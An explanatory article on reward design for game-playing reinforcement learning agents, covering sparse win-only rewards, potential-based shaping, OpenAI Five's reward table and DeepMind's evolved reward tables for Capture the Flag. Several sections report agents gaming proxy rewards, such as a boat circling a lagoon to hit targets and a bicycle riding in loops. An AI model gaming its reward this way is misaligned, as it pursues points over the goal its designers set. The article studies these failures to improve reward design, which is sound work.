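# Learned internal rewards in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

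## What is a reward signal, and why not reward only the win?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called reward. Usually a person writes the rule that produces this number, such as points for winning a game or a penalty for crashing a car. In a smaller line of research, a second automatic process does part of that job by adjusting the rule while the program learns. A prominent example from the AI company DeepMind is *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). It describes programs trained to play Capture the Flag, a team game inside the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Each program had its own table of reward values for events such as picking up a flag, and an evolutionary process changed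 the tables based on which programs won.

That arrangement is elaborate for a game with a clear result, but when DeepMind's researchers tried a simpler one as a baseline, the program learned nothing. The baseline gave a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It would seem safer as well as simpler, since the program could get a positive reward only by winning.

### The basic terms

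The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and may receive a reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In the Capture the Flag work, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. The network takes in an image of 84 by 84 pixels, keeps a memory of earlier images, and outputs one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Learning means adjusting the parameters so that the agent becomes more likely to choose actions that tend to lead to more reward.

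"More reward" here means more over the whole future, since an action that pays at once may cost a great deal later. The quantity the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99 per cent of its full value, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent.

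An agent cannot observe its return in advance, so most agents learn to predict it. This prediction, called the value function, estimates the return the agent will collect from its present situation if it keeps acting as it does now. The estimate speeds up learning because the agent can judge an action before seeing all its consequences. If the predicted return jumps after the agent takes a turn in a corridor, the turn was probably a good one, even though no reward has arrived yet.

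### The game and its clock

Each of the two teams has a flag in its base. A player scores a capture by touching the opposing team's flag to pick it up, carrying it home and touching the home flag with it. If an opponent has taken the home flag, the player can't score until it is back in place.

Players can also tag opponents, who are sent back to their own base after a delay. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying. The dropped flag returns immediately to its base if a player from the team that owns it touches it. A player from the other team who touches it picks it up and can try again to capture it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

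Jaderberg and colleagues trained their agents in two-against-two matches. The map layout changed from match to match, so an agent could not memorise a route. Each agent acted 15 times a second, or 4,500 steps in a five-minute match, and training ran for two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches. An agent rewarded only for results would therefore receive about 450,000 rewards from which to learn how to make two billion decisions.

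### What a result can teach

The win-only baseline agent in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) received zero reward at every step of a match except the last. The training chart published with DeepMind's announcement of the work shows the agent's Elo rating, a skill score whose differences predict win probabilities, staying close to that of an agent acting at random.

Discounting is part of the explanation. The researchers set the discount factor to 0.99 per step, and the result always arrives at step 4,500, however well the agent plays. At the first step, a win is therefore worth 0.99 to the power 4,500, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The table gives the weight of the result at other points in the game, along with the weights under a much milder discount for comparison.

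| Time before the end | Steps | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.99978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 75 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 10 seconds | 150 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 30 seconds | 450 | 0.011 | 0.90 |
| 1 minute | 900 | 0.00012 | 0.82 |
| 5 minutes | 4,500 | 0.00000000000000000002 | 0.37 |

The horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, is a common shorthand for how far ahead such an agent effectively looks. For γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, or just under seven seconds of play. Running to the other base and back can easily take longer. So the win-only agent had a usable signal about the last few seconds of each match, when the result was often already settled, and practically none about the rest.

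The training system made this worse by cutting each match into pieces of 100 steps and updating the network from batches of them. A match yields 45 pieces, and only the last contains the result. In the other 44, the agent had to use its own value function to estimate the rewards that would come after the piece ended, and early in training that estimate was useless. The result could affect learning in earlier pieces only as the value function improved, one piece at a time, and its effect shrank by a factor of about 2.7 with each piece.

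The discount factor can be set higher than 0.99. The right-hand column of the table uses one with a horizon of one full match, under which the result still carries 37 per cent of its weight at the opening step. This makes the baseline weaker evidence against rewarding only the win. The agent failed with a win-only reward at a discount factor of 0.99, where it could hardly have succeeded, and we don't know how it would have done with a longer horizon.

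Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, an agent that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a five-a-side strategy game whose matches last about 45 minutes. When they took an already skilled agent with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizon they tried, between six and twelve minutes. They also trained an agent on wins and losses alone, with a horizon of an hour. It learned, but needed far more experience than an agent rewarded for intermediate events.

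Even with a milder discount, learning from the win alone remains difficult because the result doesn't show which choices led to it. Suppose a team wins 3–2 after its two players make 9,000 choices between them. Those choices include some minutes of wandering, a collision with a wall, and one tag that stopped an opponent a few steps short of a capture. They all receive the same +1. Working out which choices deserve it is called the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961.

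Averaging over many matches would eventually separate the good choices from the lucky ones, since good choices occur slightly more often in wins. But the effects are small, so this takes many matches. If a habit raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes roughly 20,000 matches with the habit and 20,000 without. A learning agent tests many habits at once, so these figures are only a rough illustration of how noisy a single result is when three other players also affect it.

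Pignatelli and colleagues argue for separating sparse reward from delayed reward, which researchers often mention together. Reward is delayed when actions regularly affect the outcome but the effect arrives late. It is sparse when the outcome hardly varies with what the agent does, except in a few rare cases. The win-only version of Capture the Flag has both problems, and sparseness is probably the worse one for a beginner. To score, an agent acting at random has to cross an unfamiliar maze, touch the opposing team's flag and find the way back while its own flag is at home. Two teams of such agents will mostly draw 0–0, and a draw gives no reward, whatever the agents did.

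This last problem is one of exploration, which means finding a success in the first place. Credit assignment can begin only once there are successes to learn from. Pignatelli and colleagues note that in practice it is hard to tell which of the two has failed. The Capture the Flag baseline is an example, since its flat curve fits either explanation. The experiment does show that the reward was the obstacle. A second baseline with the same network and the same opponents (copies of itself) differed only in receiving points for intermediate events, and it did learn.

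Whether rewarding only the win is enough seems to depend largely on how often the agent already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for video-generating models trained on success or failure alone. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with paths that do not cross, the rate started at 2.4 per cent and ended at 2.5. For language models learning mathematics, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that no scheme with an extra reward for intermediate steps gained more on average than rewarding the final answer alone, and that weighting the extra reward heavily did harm. The likely reason is that, unlike an untrained network in a maze, a model that already solves some of the problems has both successes and failures to compare.

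### Rewarding something besides the win

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate events so that the agent learns faster than it would from the final outcome alone. *FightLadder* (2024), a set of test environments built on fighting games, is a typical example. It first gave +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser of each round, but standard algorithms could not learn to play well from that. It then added an immediate reward for damage dealt and an immediate penalty for damage taken.

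Damage is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the designer wants. Proxies are useful because they are easier to observe than the real goal or are available sooner. But they differ from that goal, so a badly chosen proxy can lead an agent to pile up points and lose the match. The choice of weights also matters. In *FightLadder*, a user can make the agent more or less aggressive by changing how much damage dealt counts relative to damage taken.

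The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective that matches what the designer wants. Capture the Flag presents a mild form of it. Everyone agrees what winning means and a computer can check it without error, so the only hard part is finding rewards from which an agent can learn to win. A household robot or a conversational assistant has no score that shows whether it did the job well, so the designer has to specify the goal itself as well as rewards from which an agent can learn it.

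DeepMind's researchers used evolution to search for a version of the reward that agents could learn from. Evolution here requires a population of varied candidates, a measure of how well each one does, and a rule for replacing the worse candidates with copies of the better ones, with small random changes. Repeating this many times improves the population, even if no one knows why a particular candidate did well. Match results work much better for this selection than for training a policy, because selection compares whole agents over many matches and doesn't have to divide the credit for a result among 4,500 actions.

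### Goal, reward and prediction

When an agent has its own reward, it is easy to confuse that reward with the designer's goal or the agent's value function. The goal here is for the agent's team to win. The reward is a number attached to particular events, which the agent trains on. The value function is the agent's learned, running prediction of how much of that reward is still to come.

Suppose an agent's reward table gives 1 for picking up the opposing flag, and nothing else in the near future is rewarded. When the agent is 200 steps from the flag and certain to reach it, its reward is 0 and its value is 0.13. At 50 steps, the reward is still 0 but the value has risen to 0.61. When the agent touches the flag, it receives a reward of 1. These numbers don't measure the probability of winning, which may barely have changed. Value can also be low when a win is almost certain. If a team is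 three captures ahead with ten seconds left, it has practically won, but an accurate value function will be near zero if no further rewarded events are in prospect.

A learned reward is different from a learned value function, which nearly every modern agent has, even when a programmer fixed its reward in advance. In the Capture the Flag work, the rewards themselves change. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compare reward to what psychologists call primary reward, such as food or relief from pain, which evolution made rewarding. They compare the value function to secondary reward, such as a sight or sound that has become rewarding because it predicts food. An evolved reward table is like primary reward, except that DeepMind's process kept revising the table during training, whereas an animal keeps the primary rewards it was born with.

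The Capture the Flag agents' reward is internal only in the sense that it is computed from each agent's own adjustable table of events, such as captures, pick-ups and tags. It can be confused with curiosity, but the tables contain no entry for novelty. Many researchers have built agents that earn reward for meeting something new or for improving their own predictions, which is usually called intrinsic motivation. That term goes back to a 1950 study of rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given food.

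It is also a misreading to say that the agent feels something when the number is high, because nothing in the method depends on that. Singh and colleagues write that rewards in reinforcement learning are abstract signals, and that neither the theory nor the algorithms depend on where they come from or what they mean. DeepMind's announcement is less precise. It describes agents that "generate their own internal goals" and credits everything they learned to one signal per match, won or lost. The technical paper is more exact on the second point. The agents also received the game's running points, which their tables turned into reward at each step, while the match results decided which tables were kept.

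## How do people design rewards by hand, and how do such rewards fail?

To write a reward by hand, a designer usually assigns points to events that seem to matter, trains an agent, watches what it does, then adjusts the points and trains again. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) write in *Benchmarking Potential-Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing and tuning the reward is often the main challenge in getting reinforcement learning to work.

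*Gym-μRTS* (2021), a research environment built on a small real-time strategy game, uses a typical set of rewards. The agent gets +10 for winning and −10 for losing. It also gets +1 for harvesting a resource, producing a worker or making a valid attack, +0.2 for constructing a building, and +4 for producing a combat unit. The researchers describe these weights as "picked by hand with very little tuning".

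Three combat units are worth 12 points under this table, more than a win. The researchers knew that an agent could earn more from useful activity than from winning. They avoided the obvious fix, a much larger reward for winning, because very large rewards seemed, anecdotally, to make learning worse. They kept a separate count of wins, draws and losses for reporting results, so an agent that collected points without winning wouldn't look successful.

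### Riding in circles

The best-known failure of a hand-written bonus comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the rest.

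Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a slightly different version of the story, in which the bonus is for balance, and add an example from robot soccer. The designer wants the robot to score goals, but goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. Touching the ball is much easier than scoring, and the accumulated reward for touches can outweigh the reward for goals.

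In both cases the agent can collect the bonus, undo whatever earned it, and collect it again. A designer could shrink the bonus until this is no longer worthwhile, but the right size depends on how many times the agent can repeat the cycle.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what kind of bonus a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state, meaning every complete situation the agent can be in, a number known as its potential and written Φ (phi). Promising states get higher numbers. On each step the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the bonus

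F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

where γ is the agent's usual discount factor. Moving to a much more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty.

To see what the bonuses add up to, write out the first three and discount them in the same way as any other reward. The states are s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, as do all the other intermediate terms. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero over an endless run, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

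Suppose, for example, that three places, A, B and C, form a loop. The agent starts at A and can move to B and then to C. From C it can either go back to A or step to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. A naive designer adds 3 points for each move from A to B or from B to C, because these moves lead towards the goal. Another designer instead sets potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 0 for the goal.

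| Move | Original reward | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | +3 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = +2.7 |
| B to C | 0 | +3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = +2.4 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |
| C to goal | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |

Without any bonus, going straight to the goal gives a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and circling gives 0. With the naive bonus, going straight to the goal gives 3 + 2.7 + 8.1 = 13.8. Each lap of the loop gives 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, discounted to the start of the lap. Circling forever therefore gives 5.7 / (1 − 0.9³), or about 21, which makes it the best policy.

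With the potential-based bonus, a lap is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6, which is 0. Going straight to the goal is worth 2.7 + 2.16 + 0.81 × (10 − 6) = 8.1, the same as with no bonus. The agent still gets rewarded early, since its first step from A earns 2.7 instead of 0. The step to the goal offsets the early bonuses by earning 4 instead of 10.

The same cancellation works from any point in a run. The bonus lowers the expected return of every action in a state by Φ of that state, so the order of the actions doesn't change. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, including imperfect ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is also nearly optimal without it.

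Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The guarantee can fail when a run ends in a state whose potential isn't zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the leftover term for the last state depends on where the run stopped, which the agent can influence. In his example, one exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9, and leaving out the starting potential they share, shaping makes the first exit worth 900 and the second 109. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops fixes this, as the loop example does at the goal. In a game with a time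 limit, the potential must also be zero in whatever state the players are in when time runs out.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Many agents learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with its Q-values set to the potentials. The potentials therefore act as the designer's first guess at the Q-values. A poor guess doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent may take a long time to correct the guess.

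Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of such shaping depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the ordinary rewards, because these determine whether the bonuses can steer exploration. They propose adding the same constant to every potential. With γ at 0.99, adding 100 lowers every bonus by 1, except at the end of a run, where the potential stays at zero. The designer's preferences among states are unchanged, but an action the agent has just tried now looks worse than one it hasn't, which may lead it to try something new.

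The designer must also choose Φ. The ideal potential of a state would be the best return obtainable from it, which would leave the agent very little to learn, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem. In practice, the designer guesses. One of the tests in the 1999 paper, as Klassen describes it, used a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and the agent lost 1 point per step. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining return. This is a sensible guess on an open grid, but it could be a poor one in a maze, where the way to the goal may begin by leading away from it.

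Sometimes the drawbacks of guaranteeing that a bonus won't change the best policy seem to outweigh the benefits. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing methods with this guarantee on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where agents need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations to find points consistently. That bonus can distort play, and in this game it leads agents to seek out danger. Even so, none of the three methods beat the same bonus without the guarantee.

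One of those methods lets the agent collect bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. In a long episode, this penalty comes long after the actions that caused it, which is the delayed-reward problem that shaping was supposed to relieve. Forbes and colleagues' alternative uses the agent's own value estimates and adjusts a bonus only where it would change which action is best. It improved on the plain bonus, but it depends on reasonably accurate value estimates, which the agent doesn't have early in training.

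### When the original reward is wrong

The theorem takes the original reward as given, but sometimes that reward is itself wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

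The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players' and higher than it could have got by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) later presented this as a case of reward shaping, with the targets as a bonus that changed the best policy. According to OpenAI, though, the agent was training on the game's own score, and the researchers had not added a bonus for the targets. Turning the target points into a potential-based bonus would therefore not have fixed the problem, because that helps only if the agent also has a reward for finishing the race, and this agent had none. Someone had to notice that the score measured the wrong thing,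 which was apparently harder to see before they watched the boat.

### How well do experts do?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) give reason to think that these failures have a more general cause than carelessness. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, design a reward for a toy problem.

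The problem involves an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose those numbers, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They received $40, plus $10 for a top-ten result. The first 12 worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled so much that Booth and colleagues cut the grid to four by four for the rest.

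A reward of 1 for every step on which the agent was fed and 0 otherwise would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants also assigned values to intermediate states. Of the resulting rewards, 83 per cent were correct when food and water lay in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent were still correct when they lay in opposite corners. With the other 53 per cent, an agent that maximised the reward perfectly would have failed at the task in at least some layouts.

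One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. These values look reasonable as ratings of how good each state is, but the agent can collect 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking, and that is its best policy. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants scored each state on its merits in this way, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. This is much the same error as in the bicycle example, which the participants had probably heard of.

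Booth and colleagues also looked for a problem that is harder to spot, which they call overfitting. A reward is overfitted if it works well with one learning algorithm, or one choice of settings, at the expense of others. They retrained agents on the participants' rewards using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. In one case, the discarded reward produced about 138,000 fed steps out of a possible million over 5,000 training episodes, while the submitted one produced about 1,000.

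This shows that the rewards did not carry over between algorithms, but not necessarily that the participants chose badly, because they only had to do well with the algorithm they had picked.

A larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for this task, ranked the functions by how well the agents did, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gave 0.11. The learning-rate result is probably stronger evidence, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best for a given reward, while changing the learning rate only affects how the agent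 learns. These results come from one toy task, so the exact values shouldn't be expected to hold for others.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and measure success, and one to tune for learning. They also suggest that automated methods that find a reward and then freeze it may do worse than methods that tune it together with everything else.

### The reward behind OpenAI Five

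Hand design can also work very well. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent that beat the world champions, learned from 21 hand-written rewards. It later won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. Berner and colleagues print the full table of rewards, part of which appears below. A hero is the character a player controls, a lane is one of three paths between the bases, and towers and barracks are buildings that the other team defends.

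| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |

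Killing an enemy brings a lot of gold and experience, which the table already rewards, so the −0.6 penalty for the kill brings the total reward down to a reasonable level. Anyone adjusting these numbers has to keep track of such overlaps.

Three further rules modify the table. The first multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that late rewards would otherwise far outweigh early ones. After half an hour, a barracks is worth about 1.3, while a win is still worth 5. The second subtracts the opposing team's average reward, so two teams that gather gold at the same rate get no net reward for it.

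The remaining rule, called team spirit, sets how much heroes share their rewards. At 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1 all five receive the team average. In tests, low sharing worked best at the very start of training, when the agent had to learn which of its own actions helped. The researchers raised it later because they ultimately wanted the team to win.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and say that the theorem's guarantees do not apply to it. They do not apply because a hero that gains gold and then loses it keeps the reward for the gain. The health reward behaves more like a potential, since losing health and then recovering it leaves the total reward roughly unchanged.

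The team wrote its Dota 2 reward at the start of the project, using its own knowledge of the game, and reports that it worked fairly well. Over ten months of training, the team made only minor changes, mainly when new versions of the game came out. At one stage, the team noticed that all five heroes were moving together in a single lane, which earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. It began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. A later test suggested that this had made little difference.

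It is hard to say how much the reward contributed to the success. The designers knew the game well, and the agent trained on an enormous amount of play. It played mostly against its current self, so if it had learned to collect points while losing, it would often have faced an opponent able to exploit that habit. The designers also measured progress by game results against a fixed set of reference opponents, which would have exposed an agent that was only getting better at collecting points.

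Even so, the shaped reward did not perfectly track the chance of winning. While debugging, a member of the team found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero improved the agent, which then won about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered version. Random changes to the same parameters always made it worse. Setting them to zero left the shaped reward about the same, which the researchers believe is why months of training on that reward had never found the improvement.

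## How does the Capture the Flag agent learn its own reward?

Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent called FTW, short for "For The Win", to play Capture the Flag. They chose which game events would count toward its reward and marked each one as good or bad, and an evolutionary search set the size of each reward while the agents trained. For OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, researchers chose both the events and the reward sizes by hand.

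### The table of events

Each agent's reward comes from a table with one number, or weight, for each of 13 game events. The list below gives the sign the researchers assigned to each event and the points Quake III Arena awards for it by default.

| Event | Assigned sign | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
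| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who does not have the flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it does not have the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
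| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

The researchers used the Quake points, unchanged, as the hand-designed reward for their baseline agents. Only six of the 13 events earn points in Quake, and none deducts them. An agent trained on these points gets no penalty when the other team captures its flag, although it loses time in which it could have scored. The FTW agent's table has a weight for every event, and five of the weights are penalties.

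The table turns events into reward by simple look-up:

rₜ = w(ρₜ)

Here ρₜ (rho) is the event that happens at step t, w is the agent's reward mapping, and rₜ is the internal reward. On most steps, none of the listed events happens, so the internal reward is 0.

The weight depends only on the event, so a capture is worth the same at 0–0 as at 5–0, and in the first minute as in the last. Evolution could therefore increase the penalty for conceding a capture in every situation, but it could not produce a reward for playing safe when ahead.

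At each step, the network receives an image and the reward from the previous step, but not the events themselves. The reward is a hint that an event has just happened. Changing the table therefore changes one of the network's inputs as well as the quantity it is learning to maximise.

The relative sizes of the weights matter a great deal because the discount factor is only 0.99 per step. Suppose an agent is about to touch the opposing flag, and the run home will take 20 seconds, or 300 steps. Under Quake's points, the pick-up gives 1 point immediately. The capture gives 6, but 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05, so its discounted value is only about 0.3, less than a third of the pick-up's. The capture's discounted value exceeds 1 only when the agent is within about 12 seconds of home. Jaderberg and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed throughout training, so if the table undervalued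 a distant event, the search could correct this only by changing the weights.

### Two objectives, one inside the other

The agent's network and the agent's table have different objectives. The network's is the return, computed from internal reward:

J_inner = the expected value of w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …

The table's is the result of the match:

J_outer = the probability that the agent's team wins

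Both objectives are averages over the maps, the other players in the match and the randomness in everyone's actions. A draw counts as half a win in the outer objective because the formal definition breaks ties at random.

Reinforcement learning optimises the inner objective. It adjusts the network, without changing the table, so that the agent collects more internal reward. Each agent has its own table, so two agents in the same match may be learning to maximise different internal rewards, even though all agents share the same outer objective.

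The table affects the outer objective only through the network. Raising the penalty for conceding a capture changes what the network learns over the next few thousand matches, and that may change how many of them the team wins. Predicting how a small change to one weight would alter the win rate would require tracing its effect through all of that learning. The researchers instead changed the weights at random and kept the tables of agents that won. The same search adjusted several training settings, such as the learning rate.

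Jaderberg and colleagues describe the outer process as a meta-game. Each move is a choice of internal reward table and training settings, its outcome depends on the reinforcement learning that follows, and the goal is to win matches. They took the idea of giving agents an internal reward from earlier work, including that of Singh and colleagues.

Larger internal rewards do not by themselves give an agent an advantage in the search, because the method never compares internal rewards between agents. Suppose one agent's table gives 5 for a pick-up, and the agent collects 60 points of internal reward in a match that it loses, while another agent collects 8 points and wins. The search favours the second agent's table. A table of very large numbers helps only if it trains a better player.

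### What is random at the start

The initial weight for event number i is

wᵢ = ε × pᵢ

where pᵢ is +1 or −1, according to the sign in the list above, and ε (epsilon) is a random number between 0.1 and 10. The researchers drew ε from a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal ratios equal chances, so ε is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10.

The signs were therefore never random, and evolution could not alter them later. Each change multiplied a weight by a positive number, so a weight could shrink but couldn't reach zero or change sign. People chose which 13 events to include and which of them were good, so Jaderberg and colleagues' claim that the learned mapping removes "the need for manual reward shaping" is true only of the size of each reward.

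Most of these choices are easy for anyone who knows Capture the Flag, but they could be harder in other games. OpenAI Five's reward table, for example, includes a penalty for killing an enemy hero, to offset other rewards for the kill. Most people would mark that event as good, and a search with fixed signs could then never find the negative weight.

It is less clear how much of the rest was random. Jaderberg and colleagues write that they sampled the initial mapping "independently for each agent", and in their formula the weight and the sign are indexed by event, but ε is not. Taken at face value, this means ε was drawn once for each agent. An agent with ε = 2 would start with +2 for every good event and −2 for every bad one, and an agent with ε = 0.5 would start with +0.5 and −0.5.

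In that case all 30 agents started with the same relative values and differed only in overall scale. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how well an agent learns, because training balances the reward against other terms, including a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied. That bonus may dominate when rewards are very small and hardly matter when they are very large. Still, no agent would have begun with a preference for, say, defence over attack, so any such preference would have had to come from later changes to the table.

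Alternatively, the researchers may have made 13 separate draws for each agent. The 30 agents would then have started with very different reward schemes for selection to act on. Any two weights in an agent's table would have had about a one-in-four chance of differing by more than a factor of ten, so some agents would have started with a pick-up worth far more than a capture, and others with the reverse.

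A single draw is the more likely reading, but the alternative is possible. Other people's reimplementations of the agent may differ from the original on such points. *For The Win (FTW) TensorFlow Agent*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, gives a default range of 0.1 to 1 for the starting weights, so the largest is a tenth of DeepMind's.

Even a table with equal magnitudes differs usefully from Quake's points. In a failed raid, the agent picks up the opposing flag, an opponent tags the agent, and the opponents return their flag. Ignoring discounting, Quake's points give the agent +1 for this, while a starting table with ε = 1 gives +1 − 1 − 1 = −1. An agent trained on Quake's points can therefore keep earning reward from raids that achieve nothing, much as the bicycle agent did from its circles. The table's signs help prevent this even before evolution changes the weights.

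### Training a population

The search method comes from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier DeepMind paper. Researchers usually have to choose settings such as the learning rate before training begins. They often train many agents separately with different settings and keep only the best one. Population based training (PBT) also trains many agents at once, but the weaker ones copy the stronger ones during the run, and the copies then try slightly different settings.

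This has two advantages over separate runs. Less computing time goes to agents that are doing badly, and the settings can change during training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* points out that the second advantage may be particularly important in reinforcement learning, where the data an agent learns from change as the agent improves. Jaderberg and colleagues added the reward table to the things that agents copy and alter.

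Thirty agents trained in parallel on 1,920 simultaneous copies of the game. To set up a match, the system picks a map and one agent at random. It then picks three more agents from the population, favouring those of similar skill, and divides the four at random into two teams. An agent that the first one would beat 70 per cent of the time is about half as likely to be picked as one of equal skill, and one it would beat 90 per cent of the time is about one-eighteenth as likely. Close matches are more useful for learning because a predictable result carries little information.

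Close matches also make a simple count of wins almost useless for selection. If agents mostly meet opponents of their own standard, they will all win about half the time, however good they are. The system therefore estimates skill with Elo ratings, which take account of who was playing. In chess each side is one player. Here the researchers assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, which gives

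P(blue team beats red team) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the blue team's total rating minus the red team's. The system chooses the ratings that best fit the match results, counting a draw as half a win.

Adding up the ratings makes it possible to rate individuals from team results, but it doesn't account for how well two players work together. A good defender may be much more valuable beside an attacker than beside another defender. Its rating is a single number that averages over all the teammates it has had.

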